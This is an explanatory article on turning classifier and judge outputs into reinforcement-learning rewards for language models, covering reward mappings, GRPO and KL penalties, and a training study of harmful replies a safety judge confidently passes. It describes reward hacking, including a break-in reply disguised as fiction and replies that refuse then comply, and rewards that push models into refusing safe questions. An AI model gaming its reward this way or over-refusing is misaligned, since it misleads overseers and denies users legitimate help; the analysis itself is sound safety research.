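# Turning Classifier Outputs into Rewards for Reinforcement Learning, and How Policies Exploit the Conversion

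## From a classifier's label to a training signal

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that higher-scoring actions become more frequent. For a language model, an action is a response to a prompt, written one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the score is a single number called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

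For some tasks, a program can score a response by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. Most of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, so developers turn to a classifier, which is any model that assigns labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" to a response. Some classifiers are networks with one narrow job. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI describes collecting 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", training a safety model to tell the two apart, and using that model's output as a reward. Other classifiers, called judges, are general-purpose language models instructed to label a response, often against a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria.

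The training algorithm needs a numerical reward, so designers must choose a rule that converts the classifier's labels, or their probabilities, into one number. This rule is called the reward mapping. In a typical case, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses labels from the classifier Qwen3Guard to compute a safety reward of up to 1.5 points on harmful prompts, up to 0.5 on merely sensitive ones, and 0 for an unsafe answer to either. The designers chose these values themselves, since the classifier outputs only labels and their probabilities.

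### One prompt, two replies

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past front-door locks, and the policy writes two replies. The protective reply explains which locks are weak and what to fit instead. The break-in reply gives steps for opening a neighbour's door. A safety classifier takes the prompt and one reply at a time and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The protective reply gets logits of 2 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe", and the break-in reply gets 0.2 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe".

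The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For the protective reply, the probability of "safe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or 95%. For the break-in reply, it is 27%. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. This difference is the log-odds, which is 3 for the protective reply and −1 for the break-in reply. Many classifiers therefore produce just one logit. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one-logit models that learn from correct and incorrect answers and use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to turn the logit z into a probability.

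The simplest mapping gives a reward of 1 when "safe" is the more likely label and 0 otherwise, so the protective reply gets 1 and the break-in reply gets 0. A designer could also use the probability or the log-odds as the reward. The algorithm then uses only the reward, not the wording of the reply or the reason for its label.

A reward does not by itself settle whether a response should become more or less likely, since 0.8 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. Algorithms compare it with a baseline, and the advantage is the result of that comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt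 and measures each reward against the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

For rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the protective reply has an advantage of +1 and the break-in reply has an advantage of −1. In a group of two, any unequal rewards would give the same pair of advantages. Real groups are larger, with 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. *OR Else* (2026) includes the usual small constant to prevent division by zero, so the advantages in such a group are zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

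The update raises the probability of each token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one, with larger changes for larger advantages. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the update pushes sentences that had no effect on the label in the same direction as those that did. The algorithm also clips the change, so that once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its value at sampling time, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. The policy then samples new responses and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in its R1 line, for 10,400 such steps.

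### The KL penalty and where training is heading

A policy that maximises reward alone will move towards any response with a high reward, including those that the classifier has misjudged. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the starting model. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy π and the starting model π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

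In words, take the responses that the policy now writes, ask how many times likelier each has become since the start, and average the logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Training then maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β is the price of each unit of divergence. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty falls token by token. GRPO keeps the two further apart and puts the penalty straight into the objective, outside the advantage.

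*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the statistical reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable. However, the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it penalizes a step towards a better answer as much as an equally long step towards a classifier's blind spot.

This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as

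π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers drop Z and write π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. The posterior is then only as sound as the evidence.

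*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy achieves as high a J as π*. The proof starts from the divergence KL(q‖π*) for any candidate policy q. Substituting log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z and collecting terms gives J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖π*). The first term is the same for every q, and the second is negative unless q is π*, when it is zero.

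Suppose the starting model writes the protective reply 40% of the time and the break-in reply 60%, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.4 × e² = 2.96 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the optimum is 83% protective and 17% break-in. Writing the protective reply every time would raise the average reward to 1, but the penalty of 0.46 would reduce the total to 0.54, which is lower than the 0.63 at the optimum. If β is 0.1 instead, the optimum is more than 99.9% protective.

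A response with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes this kind of training as reweighting what the starting model already supports. This limit is a weak safeguard for language models, because they give almost any string of tokens some small probability, and an exponential factor can make a rare response common.

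With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing response by the same factor, so passing responses keep their relative frequencies. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, this policy approaches the starting model with the failures filtered out. At exactly β = 0, the objective no longer favours the filtered model, and a policy that always writes the same passing response scores as well as one that keeps the full variety. Dymetman also argues that a real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, and that lowering β then tends to make it collapse onto a handful of passing responses. This collapse can happen even with a perfect classifier, so it is a separate problem from a reward that favours the wrong responses.

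The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but actual runs may stop well short of it. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of 0.001, which provides practically no restraint, since a reward gap of one point would multiply the odds between two responses by e^1000. Every 400 steps its developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version instead of from the original. Some teams drop the penalty altogether, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, does by default. In such runs, how far the policy moves is limited mostly by the clipping, the learning rate and the number of steps.

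### Which changes of reward matter

Divide the formula for one response by the formula for another, and Z cancels:

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = (π0(y1)/π0(y2))·exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β)

Rewards affect the odds between two responses only through the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the odds unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states the stronger result that the added amount can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for all responses to a given prompt. A scheme that gives 0 for safe and −1 for unsafe therefore has the same optimum as one that gives 1 and 0, although the first looks like a penalty and the second like a bonus. In GRPO, the constant cancels even earlier, when the algorithm subtracts the group mean.

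Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k has the same effect as dividing β by k. A scheme of +1 and −1 is the 1-and-0 scheme doubled and shifted, so it amounts to halving β. The scale settles how far the policy moves and leaves the direction alone. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale from the advantage, so under GRPO doubling the rewards does nothing.)

Curved changes preserve the ranking of responses but widen some gaps between their scores and narrow others. This effect isn't visible with only two replies, because there is only one gap and a suitable β compensates for any change in its size. So suppose the policy writes a third reply to the burglary question, a flat refusal, to which the classifier gives log-odds of 6.

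| Reward mapping | Break-in reply | Protective reply | Refusal | Factor on the odds of refusal against protective reply, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "safe" | −1 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Probability of "safe" | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.05 |

Both mappings rank the refusal highest, then the protective reply, then the break-in reply. With log-odds, the gap between the refusal and the protective reply is three quarters as large as the gap between the protective reply and the break-in reply, but with probabilities it is only about a fifteenth as large. No choice of β makes these ratios equal. The log-odds reward pushes the policy hard towards refusing a question it could have answered safely, while the probability reward hardly distinguishes the two safe replies.

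Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the observation that any order-preserving transformation of a reward agrees equally well with people's rankings, so the rankings cannot determine which one to train on. The choice can change which of two policies scores higher. For example, one policy always writes the protective reply, and another refuses 70% of the time and writes the break-in reply the other 30%. The second policy has a higher average log-odds (3.9 against 3) but a lower average probability (0.78 against 0.95). *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that a positive linear change in expected returns preserves the order of any two distributions of behaviour, so such a change cannot cause this kind of reversal.

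Even without a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between rewards influence training. Real runs stop early and one network serves many prompts, so the gaps affect which improvements the network learns first and which it loses in exchange for others. With a single prompt and unlimited training, only the ranking would matter, because the same response comes top on either scale.

### Three places where the reward can fail

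The training reward is a proxy for the quality the designer wants. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while that quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the proxy reward without the quality. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a strict definition for single updates, under which an update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected training reward and lowers the expected intended reward. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues document such failures arising from flaws in the verifier (here called the classifier) and from rubric design, but overlook what makes verifiers vulnerable. Rubric design covers two faults that need different repairs.

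**The label is wrong.** Suppose the break-in reply is rewritten as a page from a fictional burglar's diary, and the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 97%. A bad response that passes with such high confidence is called a confident miss. The formula for the optimum multiplies its probability by the same factor as that of a good reply with the same reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this fault as the weighted share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training classifier during training that a reference panel of other judges finds were credited incorrectly. The direct way to fix the fault is to improve the classifier.

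**Correct labels can still be mapped to a reward that favors the wrong reply.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the criteria, which define what a judge checks, from the aggregation, the part of the mapping that combines several verdicts into one number. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much reward as a reminder to drink water. The policy may lack the clinical reasoning needed for the decision, but it can easily add reminders. A reply that leaves out the decision can therefore score higher by including enough reminders, even though every label is correct. The aggregation rule has to change, because a more accurate judge would return the same verdicts and the same reward.

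**No label covers what matters.** The refusal and the protective reply are both correctly labelled "safe", so any mapping that uses only that label must give them equal rewards. If a different mapping from the same labels would rank the good response first, the current mapping is at fault; otherwise, a label is missing. Using the classifier's confidence does not make up for a missing label. The log-odds do separate the two replies, but they favour the refusal, because confidence that a reply is safe does not measure how much it helps.

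The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two rewards for training another model with the Qwen3Guard classifier. The first depends only on whether the classifier labels the response "Safe". Because training for safety alone risks degrading the model, the second is a hybrid reward that adds a helpfulness score from a separate model and a label for whether the response is a refusal.

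## Turning label probabilities into one number

A classifier that answers one yes/no question, such as whether a response is safe, outputs a probability p that the answer is yes. Designers can build at least four rewards from p. The verdict reward is 1 when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The probability reward is p. The log-probability reward, log p, is 0 when p = 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0. The log-odds reward, log(p/(1 − p)), is 0 when p = 0.5 and has no limit in either direction.

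All four rank any set of responses in the same order, apart from the ties that the verdict creates, so they differ in the size of the gaps they put between responses.

### What each reward pays for

For each reward, the table gives the factor exp(r/β) by which the KL-penalised optimum multiplies a response's starting probability. The last three columns set β to 0.1 and show how many times larger this factor becomes when the response's p rises over a short range.

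| Reward | Factor on the starting probability | p from 0.001 to 0.01 | p from 0.49 to 0.51 | p from 0.990 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | e^(1/β) for a pass, 1 for a fail | 1 | 22,026 | 1 |
| Probability, p | e^(p/β) | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| Log-probability, log p | p^(1/β) | 10^10 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) | about 10^10 | 2.2 | about 10^10 |

The steps at the two ends of the scale both add 0.009 to p, so under the probability reward each multiplies the weight by e^0.09. The change in log p depends on the ratio of the new p to the old. The bottom step makes p ten times larger, which multiplies the weight by 10^(1/β) = 10^10, while the top step makes p only 1.009 times larger. The change in log-odds depends on the ratio of the new odds to the old, and both steps make the odds about ten times larger, from 1:999 to 1:99 at the bottom and from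 99:1 to 999:1 at the top.

The verdict depends only on whether p is above the threshold. A response with p = 0.51 gets the same reward as one with p = 0.999, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to raise p further once it passes the threshold. If the classifier is calibrated, 49% of responses with p = 0.51 are unsafe, yet they all get the full reward. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the share of unsafe responses just above it, but the reward is still constant on either side.

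If the classifier is calibrated, the average of p over a policy's responses equals the share that are safe, so maximising the probability reward maximises that share. The reward also stays between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses can never shift by more than a factor of e^(1/β), however confident the classifier is. Its weakness is that when all of a policy's responses have p below 0.01, those that have begun to improve earn almost the same reward as the worst ones.

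Log p makes that difference large by penalizing near-certain failures very heavily. A policy that writes nine replies at p = 0.99 for every one at p = 0.000001 has an average log p of −1.39. A policy that writes only replies at p = 0.5 scores higher, at −0.69, although its average p is 0.5 against 0.89. This suits a designer for whom one disaster outweighs many mediocre answers, unless the very low probabilities are classifier errors, because a few false alarms can then dominate the average. When p is close to 1, log p is almost the same as p − 1, so extra certainty adds little reward.

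A log-odds reward keeps rising as p approaches 1. Each tenfold cut in the remaining doubt, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%, adds another 2.3 points. Once a reply is good, the easiest way to gain those points may be to add whatever the classifier associates with safety, such as warnings or, as in the burglary example, a flat refusal. Log-odds also magnify small errors among confident passes. The page from the fictional burglar's diary had a p of 0.97 and the protective reply 0.953. At β = 0.1, rewarding the verdict leaves the odds between them unchanged, while rewarding p or log p shifts them towards the diary by a factor of about 1.2, and rewarding log-odds shifts them by a factor of 117.

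The same difference appears when a small change in wording raises the classifier's log-odds. At p = 0.99, a reward of p or log p rises by only about a hundredth of the increase in log-odds, while a log-odds reward rises by the full amount. The extra incentive is useful only if the classifier's scores still distinguish good outputs from better ones at that level of confidence, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of a classifier trained on yes/no labels.

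### Log-probability as evidence

The log-probability reward has an exact meaning at one setting of β. With r = log p and β = 1, the factor exp(r/β) is just p, and the optimum becomes

π*(y) = π0(y)·p(y) / Z.

Bayes' rule for the probability of a reply, given that it is safe, reads

P(y | safe) = P(y)·P(safe | y) / P(safe).

The two match term by term. The starting model supplies the prior P(y), the classifier supplies P(safe | y), and Z is the chance that a random reply from the starting model is safe. The trained policy therefore writes what the starting model would have written, conditional on the reply being safe. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues derive this by treating exp(r) as the probability of a yes/no event, which works only if the reward never rises above zero. Log p meets that condition, but p and the log-odds do not. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces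 the equivalence, which is older than language models, to work on control as probabilistic inference.

In the burglary example, multiplying the starting probabilities of 40% and 60% by the classifier's 0.953 and 0.269 gives 0.381 and 0.161, which normalize to an optimum of 70% protective and 30% break-in. Drawing replies from the starting model and keeping each with probability p produces the same mixture without training. Korbak and colleagues count this kind of filtering among the sampling methods that aim at the same target as reinforcement learning.

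Conditioning on an uncertain label produces a policy that still explains burglary 30% of the time, though such a policy may look badly trained. Lowering β sharpens the policy. At β = 0.1 the factor is p^10, as if ten independent classifiers had each returned the same probability and the reply had to pass all ten, so the policy almost never gives the break-in reply. But there is only one classifier, so this setting counts the same evidence ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which the reward acts as a log likelihood and a strong KL penalty makes the update modest. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters in general. When the reward is a calibrated log-probability, however, that reading implies β = 1.

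Some requirements are absolute. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. The target is then the starting model with the failing replies filtered out. The reward that corresponds to this target is the logarithm of the verdict, which is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail. Using the verdict itself as the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is less strict. At β = 0.1, it reduces the weight of a failing reply relative to a passing one by a factor of 22,026, which may not be enough if the starting model fails often.

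### One logit is not the log-odds

The log-odds use both logits of a two-label classifier, but some training code uses only one. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example for the company's reinforcement learning library, takes its reward from a small classifier that labels text "neutral" or "toxic". The developers tried the probability of "neutral", the log of the toxicity score and the raw "neutral" logit. They kept the raw logit because training converged more smoothly with it.

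Saturation is a likely reason. When the classifier gives almost all text a neutral probability above 99.9%, that probability barely changes from one response to the next, while the logit still varies. The log-odds, which are the difference between the two logits, would also have varied, and they have a clearer meaning. Neutral and toxic logits of 2 and −1 give the same probability as logits of 5 and 2, because the difference is the same, but a reward that uses only the neutral logit gives 2 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Ordinary classifier training corrects errors in the probabilities, so it constrains the difference but leaves the shared level of the two logits largely free. A policy can then earn reward by raising both logits together, without lowering the classifier's probability that its text is toxic.

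If the two logits were always mirror images, such as 3 and −3, the single logit would be exactly half the log-odds and the choice would not matter. Real outputs come close to that and still deviate. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI course forum, a student posted the outputs of a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier used in the same way, with the "not hate" logit as the reward:

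| Sentence | "Not hate" logit | "Hate" logit | Log-odds | Probability of "not hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | −4.20 | 8.82 | 0.99985 |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | −4.15 | 8.86 | 0.99986 |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | −3.66 | 7.96 | 0.99965 |

From "I do not hate you" to "I hate you", the "not hate" logit rises by 0.09, but the "hate" logit also rises, so the log-odds rise by only 0.04. From "I do not hate you" to the death threat, the "not hate" logit falls by 0.31 and the log-odds fall by 0.85. Compared with the log-odds, the "not hate" logit alone overstates the first gap and understates the second. At β = 0.1, using that logit as the reward would cut the threat's weight relative to the harmless sentence by a factor of 23, while using the log-odds would cut it by a factor of about 5,100.

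The labels are a worse problem than the mapping here. The classifier passes a death threat at 99.97%, and every reward that rises with p ranks "I hate you" above "I do not hate you". The choice of mapping changes only the size of this mistake. Using the probability as the reward makes the mistake negligible, but also removes the small, correct penalty on the threat. Three sentences are too few to show how often this classifier fails, although another user in the thread reported the same behaviour with vulgar text.

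Hugging Face's results show that the raw logit can work as a reward. On toxic prompts, mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.170 to 0.151 for a 6-billion-parameter model. The page has no toxicity figures for the other two rewards, so the case for preferring the raw logit depends on the developers' remark about convergence.

### When the question may not apply

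A yes/no question forces a model to choose even when neither answer fits. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used the language model Llama3-70B to judge responses against 100 safety rules. When they asked for a score between 0 and 1, the model nearly always wrote 0, 0.5 or 1. They switched to asking whether the response followed the rule and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gave finer scores, but the probabilities became erratic when a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as when a rule about animal protection was applied to a question about cybercrime.

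To fix this, they added a third option, "Irrelevant", which takes probability from both other answers, so P(Yes) no longer determines P(No). A P(Yes) of 0.05 could mean that the response breaks the rule, with P(No) at 0.95, or that the rule does not apply, with P(No) at 0.05 and "Irrelevant" at 0.90. Li and colleagues therefore scored each rule as P(Yes) − P(No), which gives −0.90 in the first case and 0 in the second. With only two options, the subtraction would just double the probability reward and shift it down by 1, since p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

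The log of the ratio P(Yes)/P(No) would also have used both numbers, but it can score an irrelevant rule as high as a relevant one. If the probabilities are 99.7% for "Irrelevant", 0.2% for "Yes" and 0.1% for "No", the log ratio is 0.69, the same as for a relevant rule with a two-thirds chance of "Yes". Subtracting P(No) from P(Yes) gives only 0.001. However, subtraction can't distinguish an irrelevant rule from one on which the judge is evenly split, because both score about 0.

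Li and colleagues used the scores to decide which of two responses to prefer, then trained a separate reward model on those preferences. A policy trained directly on P(Yes) − P(No) would have an incentive, absent from their use, to steer replies away from a rule's subject. Doing so would raise a reply's score from −0.90 to 0 even though the reply would not follow the rule.

### Most likely score or expected score

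Judges often grade on a scale, such as 1 to 5. People usually take the score the judge writes, which under ordinary settings is its most likely one. The judge also gives a probability to every other score, and the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected score. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, propose this average as a reward for steps in computer-checked proofs. They first restrict the probabilities to the five valid scores, so that spaces and punctuation do not count. Reply A below is their example.

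| Reply | Judge's probabilities | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on 3, 60% on 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| B | 60% on 4, 40% on 5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| C | 30% on 1, 70% on 5 | 5 | 3.8 |

The most likely score ties A with B, although the judge leans towards 3 for one and towards 5 for the other. A training algorithm that sees only the tie learns nothing from the pair. The expected score separates them by 0.8. It also drops C from first place to second, because it takes account of the 30% chance that C is terrible. (The exact figures assume that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which is the designer's decision.)

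*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the two approaches with four judge models on pairs of responses where the better one was known. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Across all settings, the expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9, without first writing out any reasoning, the accuracies on the RewardBench test set were as follows.

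| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds 3.7 percentage points of accuracy (17% × 0.22), nearly all of the 4-point improvement. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and its expected score was right on 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1-point improvement. GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of the pairs when the scale had 99 possible scores instead of 9.

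Asking the judge to reason in writing before scoring reduced the benefit of averaging. Written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one score, so the average ends up near the most likely value. Llama-3.1-8B's expected-score accuracy was 72.7% with written reasoning and 79.3% without it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a measure of downside risk from the expected score. In the example above, this lowers C from 3.8 to 2.3 but A only from 3.6 to 3.2, so A now ranks above C. Average accuracy hardly changed (88.4% against 88.0% for GPT-4o), so whether the adjustment is worth using depends on how much a designer wants to avoid the bad outcome.

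In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured a judge's consistency by counting how often its separate scores for two responses disagreed with its choice when it saw them side by side. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, their method, which takes expected scores on a finer scale, cut the disagreement rate from 23.3% to 14.9%.

These experiments test the judge on fixed responses that nobody had optimised against it. During reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit any difference in reward, including small differences that appear in the expected score but not in the most likely score. Better accuracy on fixed pairs makes the expected score a sensible default, but it does not show that training on that score produces a better policy.

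### Probability against verdict in training

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the judge's probability with training on its thresholded verdict. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that outputs only a probability in answer to a fixed question about a response. On harmful prompts, the probability reward was 1 − p_harm, where p_harm is the judge's probability that the response helps to cause harm. The thresholded reward was 1 if p_harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On borderline and ordinary prompts, both versions gave a reward of 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal, so refusing everything was a poor strategy.

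They trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 8 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. They ran every main condition twice with different random seeds. They used the thresholded reward only with Llama.

Before training, Lee and colleagues looked for errors that a policy might exploit. They set a confidence threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which Jev's confident answers were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. On a set of responses labelled by people, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors would help a policy get harmful responses through. Two open safety classifiers had similar error rates, and each shared about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. For one of them, independent errors would have produced only about 3 shared misses. Adding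 a second classifier of this kind would therefore have caught only some of the responses Jev missed.

#### Share and amount of passed harm

To follow these misses during training, the study used another classifier, Qwen3Guard, as a reference that never affected the reward. Two measures count the responses that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe and Jev confidently passes. The gate-pass rate divides them by all the responses that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe, so it gives the share of the harm that gets through. The passed-harm rate divides them by all responses to harmful prompts, so it gives the amount. The two have a simple relation:

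amount = share × proportion of responses that are harmful.

The share can therefore rise while the amount falls, if training removes visible harm faster than hidden harm. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration". They use "escape" only for a rise in the amount, which means the policy is producing more harm that the judge confidently passes. They compared the amount in the first 50 steps with the amount in steps 150–299. A run passed their test if the 95% confidence interval of the change was entirely below zero, and met the escape criterion if it was entirely above zero. Runs whose interval included zero went to human reviewers.

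In the main Llama runs, the model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, before training. This proportion is called attack success.

| Reward and seed | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed | HarmBench attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 42 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 4.0% |
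| Probability, seed 43 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 15.3% |
| Verdict, seed 42 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 16.3% |
| Verdict, seed 43 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.7% |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability on harmful prompts, including variants with other training settings or an added helpfulness reward. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11. The fall was statistically significant in 7, which passed, and the other 4 went to review. The share rose in most of the runs, so tracking only the share would have made runs that were getting safer look as if they were getting worse. Both verdict runs met the escape criterion, with rises of 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

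HarmBench scores alone would not have shown this. Both verdict runs ended with attack success well below the untrained model's, and with seed 43 the two rewards gave nearly the same final results. Single checkpoints are also unreliable. In the probability run with seed 43, attack success was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300.

The difference may come from how often each reward gives GRPO unequal scores to compare. This is a likelier explanation than the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, because these runs used a β of 0.001 and stopped after 300 steps. If all eight responses to a prompt fall below 0.5, the verdict gives them equal rewards. This and other ties left 92% of the harmful-prompt groups on Llama without a signal under the verdict reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. The probability reward still separates a response with a p_harm of 0.02 from one at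 0.20, so it may keep training the policy to remove mildly suspicious content, some of it really harmful, after the verdict reward no longer does. Lee and colleagues measured how often the signal was missing but did not test whether this causes the escape.

#### How far the result reaches

Thresholding was harmful with one judge and one policy. With yes/no verdicts from another judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. In a later breakdown by topic, the rise under the verdict reward was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not confirm a significant rise there. The study did not try log p, log-odds or a scale with a few steps between 0 and 1.

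Using a probability as the reward does not rule out escape either. Two Llama runs used probabilities from the open classifier WildGuard instead of Jev. Passed harm did not change according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but according to gpt-oss-120b's labels it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so the study would have missed the problem if Qwen3Guard had been its only reference.

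The probability reward also made Llama worse at following ordinary instructions, where the trained versions won only 23% and 34% of comparisons against the untrained model. Adding a helpfulness term on borderline and ordinary prompts raised this to 59% and 53%, while HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.7% and 3.3% of the time. The term was an expected score on a scale from 0 to 4. Expected scores are rarely used as training rewards, but the study did not compare this one with the most likely score. Qwen trained with the helpfulness term did slightly worse than the untrained model. Under the plain probability reward, Qwen's refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 18% to 48% and 77%.

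The human audit weakens the measurements on which the escape finding depends. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these, with an interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. The reference judge had overstated the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The annotators also disagreed often, and they never both labelled a confident miss "harmful". Across the whole sample, 10 confidently passed responses had a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of the 10, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one.

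The audit included no responses from the verdict runs. If Qwen3Guard overstates harm by the same factor early and late in training, the rise under the verdict reward is real but much smaller than 1.5 points. If the policy instead drifted towards harmless text that Qwen3Guard tends to flag, part of the rise could be an artefact. Human labels on early and late responses from those runs would distinguish the two cases, but the study did not collect them.

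## Bounding and centring preference scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of labels. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Such a reward model is a classifier over pairs, and the difference between two scores is its log-odds that the first response wins. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning, and a lead of 8 points means 99.97%.

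A single preference score is harder to interpret than the difference between two scores. It has no upper or lower limit, and its zero is arbitrary, because adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged and fits the training data equally well. A score of 3 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. The added constant cancels when the raw score is the reward, but if a designer applies a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, the result depends on where the zero falls.

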